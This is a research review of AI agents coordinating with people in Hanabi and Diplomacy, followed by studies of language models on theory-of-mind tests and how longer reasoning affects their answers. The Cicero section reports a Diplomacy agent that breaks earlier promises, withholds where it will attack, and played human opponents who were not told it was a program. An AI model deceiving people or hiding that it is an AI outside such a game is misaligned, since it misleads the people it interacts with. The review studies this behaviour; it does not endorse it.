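*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports a larger difference for a program that predicts its partner's intentions. Playing with 66 people, the program averaged 476 points, compared with 370 and 356 for two earlier programs. Of the 66 people, 48 liked it best.

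### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players can see their teammates' cards but not their own. They work together to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Three mistakes end the game. A player can spend one of a few hint tokens to point out all the cards of one colour or number in a teammate's hand. Hints are scarce, so good players read more into them than their literal meaning. A hint that a card is red may also mean "play this now", if both players share that convention.

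Programs that learn Hanabi by self-play develop their own conventions. Carroll and colleagues mention programs that used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would guess. Separately trained programs can't interpret each other's conventions either. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) found that teams of them scored barely more than zero.

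*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) collected published scores for two-player games. Testing conditions varied, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Program | With its copy | With other programs | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional AI, hand-written rules | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |
| SAD+AUX, self-play | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
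| Other-Play, modified self-play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Intentional AI follows rules based on how people interpret each other in conversation. It scored about half as much as the self-play program when each played with a copy of itself, but considerably more when each played with people. Other-Play's training prevents many arbitrary conventions, for example by treating the colours as interchangeable so that no single colour can take on a private meaning. This raised its score with people to about that of Intentional AI. SPARTA, a program that uses search, had the highest score with a copy of itself, 24.6, but Siu and colleagues found no published score for it with people.

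### Team score and human preference

Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 29 people. Each person played three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, the rule-based program that scored best when paired with a copy of itself. They did not know which program was which. The team scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71), but with so few people, this does not establish that the programs were equally good partners.

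The participants clearly preferred SmartBot, which they trusted more, understood better and considered the better player. Experienced players disliked Other-Play much more than novices did. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away," after Other-Play repeatedly failed to act on their hints.

People sometimes preferred the partner they scored lower with. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard when a partner's moves make no sense to them.

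Strouse and colleagues found a milder case of this in Overcooked. People delivered about as many soups with the program trained in a group as with the one trained with a human model, but they preferred the second. In a later Hanabi experiment, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), the final score predicted people's preferences less well than several other measures, including how varied a program's actions were. This evidence is stronger because the study had 241 participants, compared with 29 in the original Hanabi experiment. An experiment that records only the score can therefore miss whether people want to keep playing with the program.

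### Learning from human Hanabi players

Human data can help in Hanabi as it did in Overcooked. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two programs built using data from human games, one of which used human-regularised search. Both scored higher than human experts when paired anonymously with strangers of mixed ability. With expert partners, human experts appeared to do better than the programs, although there were few games in each group.

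Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, created simulated human partners, called human proxies, so that researchers could compare programs without recruiting people each time. They trained neural networks to imitate players in more than 147,000 games from one website, then improved the networks by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Other researchers get only 3,079 of the games to train their own programs. The table shows the two-player results and each program's error in predicting moves from other human games (lower is better).

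| Program | Average score with proxies | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Trained with an imitation of people | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Imitation, then penalised self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | not tested |
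| Imitation only | 2.12 | 0.86 |

The program that only imitated people matched their moves best but was the worst partner. It had learned from few games and made too many mistakes in unfamiliar positions, and in this version of the rules three mistakes reduce the score to 0. The program that trained with an imitation of people responded well to people and was a good partner, even though its own moves did not resemble theirs.

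Off-belief learning did best among the methods that used no human data. Its training starts from play that relies on the literal content of a hint, not on guesses about why the partner gave it, which leaves less room for private conventions. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse, so its success in Overcooked did not carry over to a game with hidden cards.

Human data still helps when there is enough of it. With the full collection of games, the method in the second row scored 22.59, close to the 22.76 that the proxies scored together, though it had the advantage of learning from the same games as the proxies. The proxies picked the same move as a person 63% of the time in two-player games and about 44% in three-player games, and Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested them with people.

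### Language models as partners

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that uses extended reasoning, had no special training in Hanabi. In two-player games, giving it a description of the website's conventions nearly doubled its average score, from 5.43 to 9.91. Its median score was 0 even with the description, so at least half of its games ended with three mistakes and no points. The remaining games must have averaged at least 19.8 to bring the overall average to 9.91, so the model could evidently cooperate well for a whole game.

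In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.62 with the conventions and 14.38 without them. The next best program scored 14.03, though off-belief learning was not tested in these games. Each version of DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, compared with 1,000 for the other programs, so this small lead is uncertain.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compared other language models' scores with those from 80,699 games that people had logged on a board-game website. The best models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, scored at roughly the 25th percentile of the human games. Both are older than today's strongest models, and they played with copies of themselves. SAD+AUX scored 24.0 with its copy but 9.2 with people, so scores from such games may be a poor predictor of how well a program would play with a person.

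## Diplomacy, where winning depends on other players' cooperation

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. Players need help from one another to expand, although only one can win.

### How alliances work

The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each centre, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. On each turn, everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water.

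All units are equally strong, so an army that attacks an occupied province alone will fail. With one supporting unit, it outnumbers an unsupported defender two to one and drives it out. Suppose Austria attacks a Russian army and Italy has promised support. The attack works only if Italy orders support for exactly that move. If Italy misunderstands the plan or breaks its word, the attack fails, and Austria may have left its own border open.

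In the full game, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. In the no-press version, they cannot send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

Many games end in a draw because players cooperate to stop anyone from reaching 18 centres. A common scoring rule then divides 100% in proportion to the square of each player's centre count. If five survivors hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres, the squares add up to 250, so the leader scores 100/250, or 40%, and the runner-up 64/250, or about 26%. The average score across all seven players is always one seventh, or 14.3%.

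A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders on a single turn, far too many to examine. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games also does not apply, however fast the computer, because two players can both gain at the expense of a third, and the rules do not determine which two will do so.

### Imitation plus one step of search

Researchers at Facebook, later renamed Meta, built a series of programs for Diplomacy. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) described SearchBot in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. They trained a neural network to imitate the moves of human players with above-average ratings in 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy. The network also learned to estimate the final scores from any position.

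On each turn, SearchBot uses this human model to list the most likely sets of orders for every player, usually about 20 sets for a player with four units. It estimates the outcomes of combinations of these sets by assuming that everyone then plays like the human model for two or three more turns. It then uses running totals of regret, as Pluribus did in poker, to find an approximate equilibrium for the current turn, and plays its part in that equilibrium.

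This single step of search raised the average score against six copies of DipNet, an earlier program that imitated people, from 20.2% for the human model alone to 51.1% for SearchBot. In 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, SearchBot averaged 26.6% (standard error 3.2) and ranked 17th of 901 players.

Gray and colleagues also invited the players who had finished first and second at the 2017 world championship to look for weaknesses. In each game, one expert played against six copies of the same program, and the two experts played a combined 35 games against each program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the human model and 5.7% against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, so a lack of practice does not explain their low score against it. However, the format put them at a disadvantage, because six copies of one program choose moves in the same way and their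 moves therefore tend to fit together.

### Self-play from scratch

SearchBot relied on human games to choose which orders to consider and to predict what would follow. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained their program, DORA, without human games, using self-play with a one-step search.

Without human examples, DORA had to discover good orders for itself. In one position the researchers describe, France is doing well, but only two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a French unit. A random choice would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead took sets of orders that already looked good, changed the orders of a few neighbouring units and kept the best changes.

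The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player version, France against Austria, where cooperation plays no part. Leading players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before the official games. DORA averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck, and won all 13 games as Austria. Its play was still far from an equilibrium, since a program the researchers trained only to beat DORA won about 90% of the time.

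The results were different in the seven-player game. The table shows the average score of one program playing against six copies of another. An equal share would be 14.3%. The "human-start program" began self-play from networks that imitated people, and during training it kept choosing from orders the imitation network proposed.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
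| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Human-start program | 0.5% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start program | 2.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among programs that play like people, but those programs did far worse among copies of DORA, so weak play does not explain its result. DORA had learned conventions that worked when every player shared them. A second run of the same training produced different conventions that conflicted with the first, as keeping left conflicts with keeping right in a corridor. The human-start program, which had most of the same training but began from human conventions, beat SearchBot easily.

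Skill can make up for some of this mismatch. Among six copies of DipNet, which is much weaker than SearchBot, DORA scored 22.8%.

### Diplodocus

The next program, Diplodocus, combined self-play with human-regularised search, which penalises straying from human play. Jacob and colleagues had already used such a search in no-press Diplomacy, where it predicted people's orders as accurately as pure imitation did and played considerably better. Diplodocus used the penalty throughout self-play, so it learned to value positions assuming that the other players would be strong and recognisably human.

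People differ in how closely they follow common practice, so when Diplodocus predicts the other players, it varies the penalty for departing from human play over a thousandfold range. With the largest penalty, the simulated players act much like the people in the recorded games, and with the smallest, they mostly choose whatever scores best. Diplodocus uses the smallest penalty for its own orders, so it can account for ordinary human behaviour in others without being limited to it. The exception is the first turn, when it stays closer to the openings people play.

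Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus and two other programs in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each program played 50 games, each with six people who knew that one player was a program but not which one. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the programs, who played at least five games, and accounts for the strength of their opponents and the countries they played.

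| Program | How it learned | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a strong tie to human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker tie | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Training to beat an imitation of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 percentage points, and the person ranked second averaged 25% over only 13 games, so Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or that the tournament alone clearly distinguishes it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players also judged the programs' games without knowing which program was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program, and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

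Diplodocus still surprised experienced players. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early, which people would often take as an act of war. It also tended to abandon areas that people consider vital and push into others that were easier to defend. One player suspected that copying this would improve their average score, but hated the idea of throwing away a promising game.

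### How Cicero negotiates

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) moves on to the full game with Cicero, which also negotiates in English. Cicero combines a search similar to Diplodocus's with a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, which the researchers trained further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.

Cicero begins by predicting what the other players will do. A network trained on human games estimates each player's likely orders from the position and from that player's conversation with Cicero. Human-regularised search then adjusts the estimate towards orders that would benefit that player. If a player promises a move that would hurt their own position, the search lowers the move's estimated probability, without using a separate lie detector. Cicero also allows for what each player cannot know, such as an attack it has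 arranged in private with someone else.

Cicero then searches for the orders with the highest expected value against these predictions, with a slight preference for orders that fit the messages it has sent. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England's fleet will leave the English Channel 85% of the time and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack about 90% of the time and attacks first. If England accepts only if France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies in place.

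To turn its plan into a message, Cicero gives the language model the orders it intends to play and the orders it wants the recipient to play. For the recipient, Cicero considers only orders that the player seems likely to accept, and picks the ones that most benefit Cicero. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with Italy's support, the model might ask Italy for that support. The language model therefore does not have to work out the strategy.

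Human messages do not come with a record of the sender's plans, so the researchers had to infer the plans before training the model this way. They trained another network to predict both players' orders from their conversation, using only exchanges in which the players seemed truthful. They then labelled every message with the orders this network predicted.

Experts compared unfiltered messages from Cicero and from a model that saw only the conversation. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan and 87% consistent with the position on the board, compared with 76% and 62% for the simpler model. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages and 21% of the simpler model's as notably high quality.

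Finally, Cicero filters its draft messages. One group of filters detects nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another removes messages that would make the planned orders less likely, and rejected about a quarter of the drafts in a separate test. A third estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and blocks those that would hurt Cicero, for example by telling a player where it is about to attack.

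Cicero generally tells other players what it plans to do. However, it revises its plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the latest version at the end of the turn, so its final orders can break a promise that matched its plan when it was made.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. The researchers did not tell opponents they were facing a program, and no in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the short negotiations helped Cicero go undetected, since people in a hurry also make odd mistakes. They also note that Cicero considered only how its messages would affect the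 current turn, not how they might affect its relationships with other players over the whole game.

### Did strategy or communication win the games?

Diplodocus had achieved an average score of 27% without sending any messages. This score is not directly comparable with Cicero's because Diplodocus faced different players under different conditions, but it does raise doubts about how much Cicero's negotiating contributed to its results.

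*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) investigated this in two experiments. In the first, copies of Cicero played 180 games against each other, and only three of the seven copies in each game could send messages. Those three wrote normally in a third of the games. In another third, only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest they sent random messages from old human games.

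The kind of message made little difference. Compared with random messages, the best alternative added an estimated 0.2 supply centres (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia, a country of middling strength, added 2.8 (2.0 to 3.6). But the estimate for messages is too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit, since 0.9 centres is almost a fifth of the average player's share of the map. Copies of Cicero also need to talk less than people do, because they all predict and plan in the same way.

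The second experiment consisted of 24 games with people. Each game had two to four human players, who knew that programs were taking part, and Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 if every place had an equal chance of winning. It finished with more centres on average than people did with each of the seven countries, but the gap ranged from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

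To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned orders before each negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its records. They trained a program to translate messages into orders. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested action that had not been in the recipient's plan. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Attempts to persuade Cicero succeeded less often, at 8.6% for people and 7.0% for other copies of Cicero.

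This is good evidence that Cicero changed people's plans less often, but it doesn't necessarily show that Cicero negotiated badly. Cicero looks for requests that the other player is likely to accept, and this measure can't count a request as a success if the player already planned to do it, even if the request helps the two coordinate. People may also have resisted Cicero's suggestions because they suspected it was a program.

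People were more suspicious of Cicero than of each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. An automatic check flagged broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, though only about half of the flagged cases were real. People also lied to Cicero more often. They labelled 273 of their own messages to it as lies (about 5.3%), compared with 45 of their messages to other people (about 2.0%).

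Wongkamjan and colleagues also conclude that people can reliably recognise Cicero, which had gone unnoticed in the league. They scored players' guesses on a scale where 1 means identifying every program and mistaking no person for one, and the average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. The final score may overstate the players' skill, because about two thirds of each person's opponents were programs, and a player who called everyone a program would score around 0.8 on the usual version of this measure.

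Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that Cicero won through strategy and had not mastered communication. Their results support the claim about communication better than the claim about strategy. They never tested Cicero against people while it sent no messages or random ones, so nobody knows how many of its 20 wins it would have lost. A direct test would have Cicero play similar groups of people with and without negotiation.

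Even if Cicero won mostly through strategy, that strategy depended on its knowledge of people. Its search started from predictions of human orders, and its self-play penalised departures from human behaviour. DORA, which also used search and self-play but had no human data, finished 32nd of 43 in the no-press tournament.

### General language models since 2025

General language models can play Diplomacy without special training, but in recent experiments they have mostly played other programs. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and o1 in games with two to five players, with and without negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any language model play the full game, and used it to evaluate 16 models. Even models with 24 billion parameters could play a game through to a win, for about $1.

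For part of that evaluation, selected models played France in 20 games each, always against the same opponents. The main score gives a model one point for each year it survives, one for each supply centre it holds at the end and, if it wins, one for each year left to play. Keeping the opponents the same makes comparisons between models fairer, but the score does not separate tactical skill from negotiation. France is also the easiest country to play, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues.

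*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China. Seven copies of the model played the seven states, each with a character based on historical texts, so no people took part.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares models with people more directly, by analysing the messages both write. It uses a language model to label tactics, such as reassuring another player about their position, and examines how these tactics relate to success in the game. This analysis can show whether models negotiate in the same style as people. Researchers would need to enter the models in games with people, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with Cicero, to find out whether people would trust them enough to cooperate.

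## Theory-of-mind tests and the effect of longer reasoning

In Diplomacy, Cicero took into account what each rival could not know. Psychologists test this ability with short stories. In the best-known test, the Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested must say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

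The right answer is the basket. Anyone who considers only where the marble is will answer "the box", so the question tests the ability to separate Sally's belief from the facts. Researchers call this a false-belief test. If Sally had stayed and watched Anne move the marble, the question would reveal much less, because her belief would match the facts.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses criteria from earlier work for a good theory-of-mind test. The test should involve a mental state that differs from the test-taker's own, and it should be impossible to pass by a method easier than reasoning about minds. The second criterion is hard to meet with language models because they were trained on many versions of the Sally-Anne story.

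### Beliefs about beliefs

Questions can also ask what one person thinks another person thinks. HiToM, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), goes up to four such layers. In one of its stories, which Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, five people are in a bathroom with a green pepper in a blue suitcase. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves, and then Jacob leaves. Lily moves it to a green pantry and leaves, and then Lucas leaves. Finally, Alexander moves it back to the blue suitcase. If people see everything that happens until they leave and nothing afterwards, the answers are:

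- Order 0: Where is the pepper? In the blue suitcase.
- Order 1: Where does Lucas think it is? In the green pantry, because he left before Alexander moved it.
- Order 2: Where does Jacob think Lucas thinks it is? In the blue bottle, because Jacob left before Lily moved it.
- Order 3: Where does Lily think Jacob thinks Lucas thinks it is? Also in the blue bottle.

A model can answer questions about stories like this one by finding whichever person in the question left first and giving the pepper's location at that moment. This shortcut works however many layers the question has, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed each person's thoughts. The shortcut can fail when the characters talk to each other, and some HiToM stories include characters who lie.

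Two other benchmarks are closer to everyday life. ToMATO's questions are about conversations between characters, such as a restaurant owner who is reluctant to admit to a friend that he has money problems. The questions cover beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions and knowledge, up to the second order. Language models played the characters, and the correct answers come from private thoughts the models wrote in those roles. ToMBench covers similar mental states at the first order, in many kinds of situation. One of its questions is about why a girl smiles at her friend.

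### The dispute over what a pass proves

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models could solve false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. The cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman soon replied that small changes to the stories made GPT-3.5 fail. For example, when a character looked at a transparent bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", the model still answered that she believed it held chocolate.

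Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to models and people in 2024. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at recognising when a character had said something tactless by mistake. The models in this dispute are now obsolete, but it led many researchers to alter familiar stories when testing newer models, to see whether they still answer correctly.

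### Nine models on three benchmarks

Models that use extended reasoning have improved greatly at mathematics and programming. Gong and colleagues tested whether they also do better on theory of mind. They compared five models that use extended reasoning with four that do not, on all three benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
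|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, then o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, then DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off, then on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off, then on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning models did worse in all five comparisons on ToMATO and better in all five on ToMBench, by an average of about 3 percentage points on each. On HiToM, there were large differences in both directions. Only the two Qwen3 comparisons isolate the effect of reasoning, since they use the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The models in the other pairs also differ in their training.

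On ToMBench, reasoning helped most on questions about beliefs. DeepSeek-R1 answered 90.2% of them correctly, compared with 81.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning gave no such advantage on questions about desires, where Qwen3-32B without reasoning tied with o3 for the best score, at 68.9%.

On HiToM, the effect of reasoning depended on the number of layers.

| Order of question | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o3 |
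|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 91.2 |
| 2 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 38.3 | 46.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 at the first order but fell far behind at higher orders. DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on four layers as on one, which would be odd if it worked through the layers one at a time. It may have used something like the shortcut above.

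Gong and colleagues also varied how much o3 reasoned. Its HiToM score was 83.8% at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. Both scores are well above GPT-4o's 60.7%, so the results are more evidence against very long reasoning than against reasoning itself. On ToMATO and ToMBench, the effort setting made almost no difference.

### Did the models run out of space?

Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms theory of mind. They point out that DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct answers tend to be shorter.

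A limit on answer length may explain part of this more simply. Where they could adjust the setting, the researchers let each model write at most 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly four or five characters per token, that is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English text. The limit may therefore have cut off many of these answers before the model chose an option. It could also have lowered o3's score at high effort, if it applied to the model's hidden reasoning. Counting the unfinished answers, or repeating the test with a higher limit, would show how much of the loss the limit explains.

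In one experiment, the researchers stopped the reasoning at a set length and made the model answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on HiToM, compared with 48.1% when it reasoned freely and 55.8% with reasoning off. For Qwen3-32B, the best limit on HiToM was 2,000 tokens, barely shorter than the general limit, so having to give an answer may have mattered more for that model than thinking less.

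A second method interrupted a model when it was about to write "wait" for the third time, since the word usually begins another round of checking. This raised the HiToM score of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, from 57.1% to 70.1%. Qwen3-8B rose from 48.1% to 55.7%, and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. Both experiments shorten the reasoning and force an answer at the same time, so neither can separate the effects of the two.

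The limit probably explains less of the loss on ToMATO, where wrong answers were less concentrated among the longest ones. Qwen3-8B's accuracy there fell most on second-order questions. With reasoning on, it dropped from 59.5% to 49.3% for second-order beliefs and from 66.0% to 51.8% for second-order intentions, but stayed at about 72% for first-order beliefs. Interrupting the model's reasoning at the third "wait" brought its overall ToMATO score back to 70.0%, almost the same as with reasoning off.

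### The effect of multiple-choice answers

HiToM questions come with a long list of possible answers, 15 for the story about the pepper. Gong and colleagues noticed that reasoning models often went through the list looking for an option they could justify, instead of working out the answer from the story. The researchers removed the options and asked for the location directly.

When the answer options were removed, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and Qwen3-8B's score with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Qwen3-8B's score without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. Reasoning therefore lowered Qwen3-8B's score by almost 8 percentage points when the model could see the options, but raised it by about 12 when it could not. Much of the model's apparent loss of theory of mind on HiToM came from the format of the test. Removing the options may also have shortened the reasoning,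 so the effect of removing them could overlap with the effect of the token limit.

The researchers then had models reason before seeing the answer options. This helped on HiToM but not on the other two benchmarks, whose questions often have many reasonable answers. For example, a girl might smile at her friend for many reasons, and a model that settles on one before seeing the options may find that none of them match.

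Gong and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps less with theory of mind than with mathematics because the intermediate steps are harder to check, but their results fit this explanation poorly. Of the three tests, HiToM is the most like a logic puzzle, since every step follows from who was in the room, yet it had the largest losses. Reasoning helped in every comparison on ToMBench, whose questions are much vaguer.

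A moderate amount of reasoning also helped on HiToM. When the researchers asked ordinary models to work step by step, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B from 52.5% to 64.7%. (Both started slightly lower here than in the main comparison.)

### Evidence that reasoning makes answers more reliable

De Haan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model a set of psychological tests on which most language models had done worse than children aged 7 to 10 in 2023. They also ran Claude with its extended reasoning switched off.

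The standard tests were too easy to show much difference between the models. Every model passed the first-order Sally-Anne stories, and only Grok 3 mini made a mistake on the second-order ones. On stories about lies, jokes, sarcasm and bluffing, Claude did equally well with and without reasoning. On longer stories with several layers of belief, Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 92% without.

The difference was larger on new stories that included changes like Ullman's. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without extended reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected its answer, explaining that Jake had packed the box himself. On 14 questions of this kind, Claude scored 10 out of 14 with extended reasoning and 7 without.

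Claude got the same four questions wrong whether or not it reasoned for longer. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is gone. Claude recognised "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. This was apparently wrong because the flower is on top of the suitcase, so Adu would see it as soon as he walked in. No model answered this story correctly.

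De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more consistent at reaching answers it could already find, but does not give it a new kind of theory of mind. They also cite published results on FANToM, a test based on conversations in which some characters miss part of what is said. FANToM gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of a given type about a story, so small gains in reliability can produce much larger gains in score. If a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five in a row right 59% of the time. At 97% per question, it will do so 86% of the time.

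The test with altered stories is small, and the researchers scored the two kinds of model slightly differently, judging reasoning models by their visible reasoning and other models by a follow-up explanation. Still, the two papers are compatible, because reasoning can help a model notice a detail in a short story but can also use up the model's space on a long puzzle with 15 options.

### Reading "some" and "or" literally

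Longer reasoning can also change how a model interprets a speaker. If a teacher says that some students passed, most listeners conclude that not all did. Logically, "some" is still true if everyone passed, but a teacher who knew everyone had passed would normally have said "all". Similarly, people usually take "soup or salad" to mean one or the other, although in logic "or" allows both.

In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models what the speaker of such sentences believed, and varied only how long the models reasoned. The literal and everyday readings are both permissible, so the study measured which one a model chose, not whether it was right. In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning led to a more literal reading of "some", "or" or both. Qwen3-32B's use of the everyday reading fell by 51 percentage points for "some" and 47 for "or". GPT-5's fell by 21 and 19 points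 between its lowest and highest effort settings.

To see when the reading changed, the researchers cut off a model's reasoning at different points and made it answer. Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" in 36% of cases with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% after it finished reasoning. In about two thirds of its attempts, it gave the everyday reading early on and the literal one in its final answer. A token limit probably doesn't explain the shift, because the models could write up to 8,192 tokens and the researchers counted only answers that chose one of the readings.

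Some models showed the opposite effect. Reasoning made DeepSeek-V4-Pro 9 points more likely to choose the everyday reading of "some", and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 21 points more likely to choose it at its highest setting than at its lowest. When Kou and colleagues replaced yes-or-no answers with a choice of three, Claude was instead 5 points less likely to choose that reading at its highest setting than at its lowest. As with HiToM, the question format can determine the direction of the effect.

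Reasoning also tended to help, or at least did no harm, when the meaning depended on the situation. For example, a listener has to work out that "I wore gloves" means no when it is the reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 17.5 percentage points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. The shift towards literal readings therefore seems to be specific to words that also have a precise meaning in logic, perhaps because models read them as they would in a mathematics problem. This could still matter in practice, because a person who reports that "some of the tests failed" would not expect an assistant to allow for the possibility that they all did.

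### Models released since mid-2026

Recent models still make many mistakes on higher-order questions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports tests from September 2026 on a new set of 1,800 questions. When asked to reason step by step in their answers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 59.1%, Gemini 3 Flash 57.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 45.6%. With a different procedure, HopTrace, all four scored between 70% and 73%. Changing the procedure made more difference than changing the model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 27 points. The main runs did not use extended reasoning, so these scores are not the highest the models could achieve.

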